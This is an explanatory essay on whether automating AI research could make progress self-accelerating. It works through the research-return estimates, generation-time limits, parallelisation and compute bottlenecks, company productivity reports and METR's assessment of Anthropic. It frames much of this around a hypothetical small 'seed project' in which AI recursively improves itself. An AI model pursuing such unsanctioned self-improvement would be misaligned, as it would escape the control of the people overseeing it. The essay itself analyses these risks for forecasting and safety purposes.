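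Other errors could push r in either direction. Counting only language papers leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, a way of wiring deep networks that came from computer vision. OpenAI's staff numbers leave out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than research at the companies, so including it would lower the growth in effort and raise r. The estimates also mostly ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, and counting those would raise r too. But algorithms improved while computing power was growing very quickly, and some of the improvements only help at large scale, so a project with a fixed number of chips should expect a lower r than the historical estimates.

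Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, worked out what the estimates from paper counts would mean after full automation. Their many co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The calculation is simple enough to follow:

1. Average the central estimates for the three fields. This gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01.
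2. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long.
3. Assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the current pace. The next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months.
4. After nine doublings and about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

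This holds only if r stays the same and nothing else gets in the way, as Chan and colleagues say. But even without a bottleneck, the estimated λ of 1.40 is a problem. It means that doubling the number of researchers would produce 2.6 times as much progress, when duplicated work should make the gain less than double. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to pin down each exponent separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable.

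The time to a tenfold pace depends on the difference between the exponents as well as their ratio. If both exponents were half as large, r would be unchanged, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the last instead of 76%. Reaching a tenfold pace would then require 17 doublings and about 32 months. We may be able to use the estimates of r to judge whether progress would accelerate, but they are a poor guide to how soon. The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts at today's pace, whereas full automation would probably bring an immediate jump in the number of researchers.

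Eth and Davidson (2025) had earlier reached a similar conclusion in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, arguing that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Both are also among Chan's co-authors, so this is not independent confirmation. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. A seed project could run only the software loop, the least promising of the three, because it would have no chip factories.

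That 50% seems a fair reading of the evidence. The historical data make accelerating returns plausible, but they come from human researchers with a rapidly growing supply of chips, and a seed project would have neither.

### How long each round takes

If every doubling takes 76% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months. On a graph, efficiency rises towards a vertical line and passes every finite level before reaching it. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and the continuous equation produces one whenever r is above 1 and stays there. No one expects efficiency to become infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. Ord shows that one reason is how the equation treats time.

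He begins with a mathematical point. Growth can be faster than any exponential without ever reaching a vertical asymptote. Suppose that dA/dt = f(A) for some function f. The time needed to get from A₀ to infinity is the sum of all the small steps on the way, or

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

Growth has an asymptote only if this total is finite. The total is finite when f(A) is A raised to any power above 1, which is why the standard models always have an asymptote. It is infinite when f(A) = A · log A, but growth is still extremely fast. Starting from 2, A reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. This kind of growth can occur if each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because they learn a little from each other.

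This exception becomes the normal case once we include the time it takes to design, train and test a better AI before it can help build the next one. Ord calls this the generation time, by analogy with population growth and nuclear chain reactions. If improvements took effect instantly, the exception would hardly matter, because it would apply only when f fell within a narrow range.

Two imaginary projects both start at a capability of 2. The first squares its capability every six months, so its gains keep growing. The second only doubles its capability each round, but each round takes half as long as the one before.

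| Round | Six-month rounds: time elapsed | Level | Halving rounds: time elapsed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 4 | 6 months | 4 |
| 2 | 12 months | 16 | 9 months | 8 |
| 3 | 18 months | 256 | 10.5 months | 16 |
| 4 | 24 months | 65,536 | 11.25 months | 32 |
| 5 | 30 months | 4.3 billion | 11.6 months | 64 |
| 10 | 60 months | about 10³⁰⁸ | 11.99 months | 2,048 |

The first project makes enormous gains, but it completes only two rounds in the first year and 20 in ten years, so its level is always finite. The second project makes much smaller gains, but all of its rounds, however many there are, fit into twelve months. In theory, it reaches infinity first. Ord proves that, in general, there is an asymptote if and only if capability grows without bound and the generation times add up to a finite total. For the total to be finite, the generation times have to shrink towards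 zero quickly enough. Rounds of 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months, following the pattern 6/n, would shrink too slowly, because their total has no limit.

In 1985, the American AI theorist Ray Solomonoff described an explosion in which each round of improvement takes half as long as the one before. If AIs took over the work of making computers faster, each doubling of computer speed would also double the speed at which they worked. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

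No real project could follow this pattern for long. In the twelve-month example, the tenth round takes less than nine hours and the twentieth about 30 seconds. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs now take three months or more. AI could make them much shorter, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time per round can get arbitrarily close to zero.

A lower limit on the generation time rules out the asymptote but still allows very rapid progress. If the second project could never complete a round in less than a month, its rounds would stop getting shorter after 10.5 months, and it would then double its capability every month. After two years, it would be about 65,000 times above its starting level, compared with 16 times if every round had taken six months. Ord considers it plausible that progress would speed up as machines replace people and rounds get shorter, continue for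 a while at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off. It might level off well below the limits of intelligence, for example because the training data run out or because neural networks can't support further improvement. He adds that RSI could be dangerous even without this acceleration, since a constant tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year.

The limit also affects the 17-month estimate. There, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days, far less time than a large training run takes. That pace is still possible, because a single new model can be several times better than the last, but improvements would reach the AI researchers later than the continuous equation assumes. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could get around the delay by improving the same model after its main training run, or by finding algorithms that need less training. They say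 it is unclear how far either can go.

The fastest loops are tempting for a small project because they also cost the least. An agent can rewrite the software around its model in seconds or minutes. Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself doesn't change, and the shrinking gains in the self-improvement experiments of 2025 and 2026 are consistent with this. Improving pretraining, the long first stage of training on text and code, takes months. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

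It would also be hard to tell from the outside which path a project was on. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but continuing that pattern would not make it infinite by any finite date. No finite run of measurements can show whether growth will have such a vertical asymptote.

Some measures could even go to infinity without much happening. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete by how long they take people. Ord argues that an infinite result on such a scale would mean only that the AI had become perfectly reliable at that kind of task. It might still be poor at other kinds.

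### Tasks that resist automation

The threshold r > 1 applies when AI does all the research. Suppose instead that people still have to do a tenth of the work, at the same speed as before, and that their work can't overlap with the AI's. Even infinitely fast AI would then make the whole process only ten times faster. If people's share fell to a twentieth, the limit would be a twentyfold speedup. To keep accelerating, the project would have to keep automating more of the remaining human work.

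Economists disagree mostly about how strict such bottlenecks are. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones models the gain in any field as depending on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress. AI that is extremely good at a few tasks can therefore have a modest overall effect.

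Gains can also fade when AI can improve only some parts of an AI system. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model whose training depends on two algorithms, of which AI is good at improving only one. If each accounts for half of the computation, making one of them a hundred times more efficient doesn't quite double the efficiency of the whole. Some components are also near their limits already. A routine that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can never become more than twice as efficient. They expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates while AI improves the parts it is good at, then slows when the other parts limit further gains. The early acceleration could easily be mistaken for the start of an intelligence explosion.

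The acceleration could also be confined to certain skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. An AI might become far better than people at mathematics, optimising code and other work that a machine can check, while making much slower progress at everything else. That would still be an acceleration, but it would not lead to superintelligence in the usual sense.

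*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case that bottlenecks can be overcome. It models a network of research sectors in which advances in one sector raise productivity in others. Automation strengthens both technological feedback, as when better software helps to design better hardware, and economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

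In one simulation, based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Tasks that resisted automation did not change the conclusion, as long as AI took over the other tasks fast enough. Ord's objection applies to the singularity at the end of such a simulation but not to the acceleration leading up to it.

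The result depends heavily on the condition about speed, and it shows only that an explosion can happen despite bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues say that there are no data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate or how much they will slow progress. The result is also less favourable to a seed project than to a large economy. Much of the feedback comes through better hardware and higher output, and the project can benefit from these only by buying chips from others with whatever it earns. Judging which experiments to run might be one of the tasks that are hard to automate. If so, a project of a few hundred people would have less human judgement to draw on than a company employing thousands.

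### How many researchers can work at once

Chan and colleagues estimate that with full automation, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, each day. In tests of AI research tasks lasting up to eight hours, models produced about 500,000 tokens per attempt, which the estimate treats as equivalent to one day's work by a human researcher. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million. The estimate also assumes that AI as good as the best human researchers would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

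Under the Jones equation, such a workforce can speed up progress without limit, because even if λ is small, enough researchers can achieve any rate of progress immediately. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this cannot be right. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles output, a second research team adds nothing if it makes the same discovery as the first. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

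His example is a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join the team, they will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible changes, make them and test them, and some changes will make sense only after they have seen the results of others. A good simulator would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to build it first.

Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". In his model, the research effort that actually counts is limited either by the number of researchers or by the tools for using them all at once, whichever is scarcer. What happens after full automation then depends on how quickly these tools improve:

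- If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard result holds and r > 1 leads to an explosion.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but still faster than the technology they serve, there is an explosion but it takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but does not make it keep rising.

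An r above 1 is still necessary for software progress to explode on a fixed supply of chips, but it is no longer sufficient. This weakens the inference from the historical estimates, because AI research has never had a workforce near this size, so the limit is untested. Trammell thinks the number of researchers has usually been the more important constraint. He still expects automated research to lead to a technological explosion, but thinks the usual evidence for its timing is incomplete.

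AI research has two obvious limits of this kind. Experiments contain calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not make each one finish sooner. And a million researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. Copies of the same AI model can share code and records without years of education, which could allow a large one-time jump in how many of them can work together. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

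He proposes measuring the limit by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time. If progress levels off at a few hundred agents, most of a workforce of millions would be wasted until coordination improved.

This would reduce a large company's advantage over a seed project. If 20 million AI researchers got only slightly further than 20,000, a company with a thousand times as many chips would have much less than a thousand times the advantage. But the small project would soon reach the same limit, which would make it harder to turn a good early result into the runaway progress that Good and Yudkowsky had in mind.

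## How far the loop runs inside the largest companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ thousands of researchers, control some of the largest computing clusters and use models they have not released. If AI progress has begun to sustain its own acceleration anywhere, the evidence should appear at these companies first. A seed project would have less of every input, so if the loop does not sustain acceleration even there, the project would need a better method than theirs.

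### Where the threshold lies

In symbols, the three-part condition for self-sustaining acceleration from Cunningham and colleagues is

[ε(Ȧ,R) ÷ (1 − ε(Ȧ,A))] · ε(R,C) · ε(C,A) > 1

A is algorithmic efficiency and Ȧ is the speed at which it improves. R is research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and chips for experiments. C is the capability of the models. Each ε is an elasticity. For example, ε(R,C) is the percentage rise in research effort when capability rises by 1%. The first factor is the return to research, r, which is λ/β in the notation of the research equation. The second is how much research effort rises as models improve, and the third is how much models improve as algorithms improve.

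To put numbers on this, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point is about 26 days of progress. Cunningham and colleagues set C equal to e raised to the index score, which makes the second factor roughly the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point. The calculation then goes as follows:

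1. Algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and so do research staff and chips for experiments. The return to research is therefore ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.
2. Across past models, multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) goes with a gain of 6.5 points. If better algorithms work just like extra computing power, the third factor is 6.5.
3. The condition becomes 1 × ε(R,C) × 6.5 > 1, so ε(R,C) has to exceed 0.15. Each extra point must raise research effort by about 15%.
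4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, since 9% is less than 15%. Research effort would have had to grow almost twelvefold over those 16 points to meet the threshold. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

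The inputs are weak, though, and changing them can reverse the result. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to tenfold a year. The engineers described their own labour, which is only part of research effort. If labour is a third of the effort, roughly its share of costs, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by only about 60%.

| Assumptions | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
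|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Labour is a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| Both changes | 7% | 3% |

The second row would mean that self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. The survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gap is for Opus 4.8, so the 9% figure combines data on two different models.

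Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure is rising. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over many models understates what the latest ones add. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, which it probably would not have allowed if the models were useless. But this compute also counts as research effort. If effort is now growing faster than algorithms improve, the return to research has fallen below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

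They also describe another way to estimate the second factor, which gives a less favourable result. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI by γ, the value of a 1% gain in capability relative to a 1% larger AI workforce. Data from 2023 imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. At 0.15, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. No company publishes the share it spends on running AI, and γ may well have changed since 2023.

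### What the companies report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, has the most detail on daily work. Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for less time in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, despite a pause in some training that summer. But the company had far more chips than in 2025, so the increase may not be due to agents.

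OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out cases with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a researcher had to step in at least once. When OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work, high-level planning was only a tiny part.

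In a November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs, but at only 25% of requests to write the code that serves models to users. The median researcher's use had reached $2,400 a day. The heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The median figure fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, and spending has risen much more steeply than the agents' success rate.

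Anthropic's figures have risen even faster. Chan and colleagues cite its reports from June and September 2026. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI's share of the code had been high for some time when its share of this work was still close to zero, so AI can write most of a company's code while people still direct nearly all of the research.

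Anthropic also tested judgement by comparing Claude's choices about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This is the company's most interesting result because many people expected humans to keep choosing the next step, although doing that is still far short of choosing a research programme.

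Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to a company report described in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* in October 2026. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually good score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

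These statements can both be true. Kavukcuoglu meant that AI helps build its successors, which doesn't require progress to speed up. As ideas get harder to find, AI may be supplying the extra research effort needed just to keep the same pace. Google's gains could then depend heavily on AI while its capability index stayed on its earlier trend. The interview also came several Gemini releases later, so the situation may have changed by then.

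### Why the measures come apart

A randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 gives good reason not to rely on how productive people feel. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The economists and machine-learning experts METR asked for forecasts also predicted a large speed-up.

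Coding agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. But people's estimates of their own speed-up may be no more accurate now. In METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026, respondents put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. Both answers could be right, since Anthropic's staff have better models and more practice, but a survey cannot establish this. METR (2026) also reviewed a risk report from Anthropic that relied on a staff survey. It objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and thought the results provided little evidence about overall risk.

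Counting code avoids relying on memory but has other problems. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A LessWrong discussion between Kwa, a METR researcher, and other users includes a limiting case. If engineers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work, then even instantaneous coding would only double the amount of code they produce. An eightfold increase therefore means that the other work got faster too, or that much of the new code needs less of it. Some of the new code will be tests, tools and quick experiments that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. This code may be useful, but it is worth less per line than the code people already thought worth their time.

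Epoch AI, an outside group, tried to get around this by estimating how much human work the code represents. It had three AI models judge how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change to Codex, OpenAI's publicly visible coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. This is good evidence that some engineers have become much faster, though it covers only one product and relies on AI judges.

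Faster engineering does not yet speed up AI progress by the same amount, because experiments and the tasks that agents can't do yet limit the pace. OpenAI gives the same caution about its own figures, and expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of code and experiments.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

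METR looked at whether the models were improving faster, which avoids the problems with surveys and lines of code. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

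The public cannot check the most important part of the argument because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that they depended on redacted material. That is better than a company's own press release, but an estimate of AI's contribution deserves less weight than the benchmark trend when the supporting evidence is missing.

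The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how individual researchers could be ten times as fast when progress has only doubled. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

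1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and only labour speeds up, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which is four to nine times.
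3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Holding the new pace for several months therefore takes a growing speed-up, perhaps tenfold by now.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, which Cotra thinks fits the model surprisingly well. The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any large number would have fitted some version of the model. The second step is very sensitive to labour's share of the research. If that share were a third instead of half, one would have to cube the speed-up in algorithms, and the range would be eight to 27 times before the third step.

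METR compared one period with another, so its figure of 1.9 could reflect either a single jump to a new steady pace or the beginning of an explosion. Whether the pace keeps rising depends on how much each new model adds. Suppose the staff reports of a fourfold speed-up in April and a twelvefold one in the autumn are both right. If Anthropic's models gained seven points on the index in between, the labour speed-up grew by 17% per point, just above the 15% threshold. If they gained 14 points, it grew by only 8% per point. Labour is only part of research effort, so the figure to compare with the threshold is lower in both cases. These numbers are inconclusive, but they justify much less confidence that the threshold is far away than the original 9% did.

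### Fast progress on what a machine can check

Self-sustaining acceleration in these companies would not necessarily lead to superintelligence, since the loop needs only the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these C₁. For broad capability to accelerate as well, their condition is

ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C₁) · ε(C₁,A) + s > 1

The first two terms determine whether improvement in algorithms accelerates. The third, s, is the percentage change in the effect of algorithms on broad capability when efficiency rises by 1%. Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.2, so that improvement in algorithms accelerates. If each 1% gain in efficiency also weakens the effect on broad capability by 0.3%, then s is −0.3 and the total is 0.9. The AI's ability to improve algorithms would then grow faster and faster, while its progress at everything else slowed.

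This could happen because training on tasks works best when a machine can score the result. A program passes its tests or fails them, but it can take years to find out whether a research direction was good. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but that the models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations for AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

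Designing evaluations is part of AI research, and it is particularly important for a seed AI, which has to test whether its successor is really better. So the weakness in judgement, which also affects subjects outside the loop, could slow the loop itself.

Tasks with checkable results aren't all easy, either. Writing inference code was one of the tasks at which OpenAI's agents failed three times out of four, although Cunningham and colleagues expected AI to help most where results are easy to verify and gave the optimisation of inference as an example. Working on a large production system is evidently harder than raising a score on a self-contained problem, even when both have a clear test. There is a similar split in company tests, where models beat people who had eight to 40 hours for an optimisation problem but often failed at complex debugging.

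Even on self-contained problems, the gains can run out. In July 2026, METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated from interviews with contributors that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% cut in training time. The agents' first improvements cost much less, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples, with the agents quickly taking those within reach and finding very few after that. This result comes from a single run, and newer models may make more progress.

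A breakthrough on a narrow task could still change this. For instance, an AI tasked only with raising its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything. Until that happens, a small project can use agents to get a first batch of improvements for very little money, but so can OpenAI, which has many more people who can judge what to try when the agents get stuck.

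## Whether a shortage of computing power stops the loop

The research equation includes the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips their experiments need. A seed project that automated its research would have far more labour than it could have hired, but the same cluster as before. Whether its progress kept speeding up would depend on how much better thinking can make up for a lack of experiments.

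### Substitutes and complements

A farmer can harvest wheat with a crowd of workers or with one driver and a combine harvester, so labour and machinery are substitutes on this farm. In a taxi firm, drivers and cars are complements, because once every car has a driver for every shift, another driver adds nothing.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of machinery, a firm that wants to keep its costs down raises its ratio of machinery to labour by σ%. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, the firm needs them in fixed proportions, as with drivers and cars.

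The standard formula for research effort with a constant elasticity is

F = [γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the computing power for experiments, L is labour, and γ is the weight on computing power. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows. F therefore stays below γ^(1/ρ) · K however much labour the project adds. The table shows how much faster research would go if labour multiplied while the chips stayed the same, with equal weights and no crowding (λ = 1).

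| σ | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as fast | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |

The ceiling is also proportional to K. With the same σ, a project with a hundredth of a company's chips could do research at no more than a hundredth of the company's maximum speed.

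Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds to an argument based roughly on the second row. Researchers at Epoch AI had used an estimate of σ from American manufacturing, 0.7, which would cap AI research at about six times its present pace. Forethought finds any cap below ten times implausible and thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. It points out that the data behind such estimates often cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, while automated research would change the ratio by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also account for extra workers but not for smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

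These are good reasons to distrust the figure from manufacturing, but they do not provide a measured one for AI.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research itself. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Staff numbers came from a business database, wages from company accounts and job advertisements, and computing prices from chip rental rates. Computing became much cheaper relative to labour over this period, so they could estimate σ from how strongly the companies shifted towards computing.

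They estimated σ in two ways. The first version counts raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58, which makes chips and labour strong substitutes. The second counts how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages because the largest models grew so quickly. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour can't make up for a shortage of computing power in AI research, as in the taxi firm example.

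The disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Suppose a company gets ten times as many chips and makes its largest training run ten times bigger. If researchers can learn what they need from tests of a fixed size, the company can now run ten times as many tests. But if each test needs 1% as much computation as the largest run, the company can run only as many as before.

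The answer changes the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. In terms of r, the return to research:

- **If σ is above 1**, the condition is the familiar one, r > 1.
- **If σ is exactly 1**, r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ). With computing at two thirds of research costs, that means an r above 3. This is the reason for the earlier correction that divided every estimate of r by three and took them all below 1.
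- **If σ is below 1**, progress accelerates without limit only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because even a fixed team of humans could then produce an explosion.

Neither estimate of σ is solid. Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on how much computing went to research, so they assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training. In the second version, this assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they admit that the result could be badly wrong. In the first version, σ fell to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently. They call this qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 implies that computing and labour are complements rather than substitutes, though 0.89 is too close to 1 to be sure. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.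 They would like companies to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to save money.

### Algorithms that work best at scale

Even if thinking replaced experiments perfectly, a project could still lack the computing power to benefit from some of the best algorithms, which are much better than their predecessors only in large training runs.

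An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by removing improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Most of the improvements increased efficiency less than twofold. A modern transformer with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network it replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

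They then trained both LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from about eightfold to 29-fold within their experiments. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers was worth a factor of 352. Dividing computation better between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else they included contributed 2.6. These multiply to roughly 3,360, and the first two make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. In a very small training run, all the progress since 2012 might be worth only a factor of 20, which is less than the improvement in chips over ten years.

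The extrapolation is long. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 runs used about a million times as much computation as the smallest runs behind the fitted trend. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better training data or anything introduced after 2023. But their measurements show that a single efficiency figure cannot describe an algorithm at every scale.

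Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that a single improvement can look like a steady flow of new ones if it becomes more valuable as computing grows. Some of the past progress that estimates of r attribute to discovery may therefore have come from buying more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues use a simple formula to show what an extreme case would mean. The usual assumption is that capability equals A · T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. They replace it with

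capability = min(A, T) · T

Here better algorithms help only while A is below T. With T fixed at 100, the results are:

| A | T | Capability if it equals A · T | Capability if it equals min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, and raising it further adds nothing. In the last row, doubling the computing power quadruples capability, because the project already has algorithms good enough to use it. A seed project in the third row might have brilliant AI researchers and many discoveries, but it would need more chips to benefit from them.

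A project without a large cluster might not recognise its best idea and could discard it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that methods whose benefits depend on scale can look unimpressive in small tests, and some might make small models worse.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the pattern may reflect what developers were looking for. Companies that expected to have more chips every year had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale. An AI told to improve itself on a fixed cluster would look for other algorithms, and might find some that get more out of small runs. This objection is serious because the experiments mostly tested methods that became standard in large models, so they provide little evidence about methods that nobody had much reason to develop. However, academic groups have worked with small clusters for years and have not found a way to match the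 largest models.

### Where the chips go

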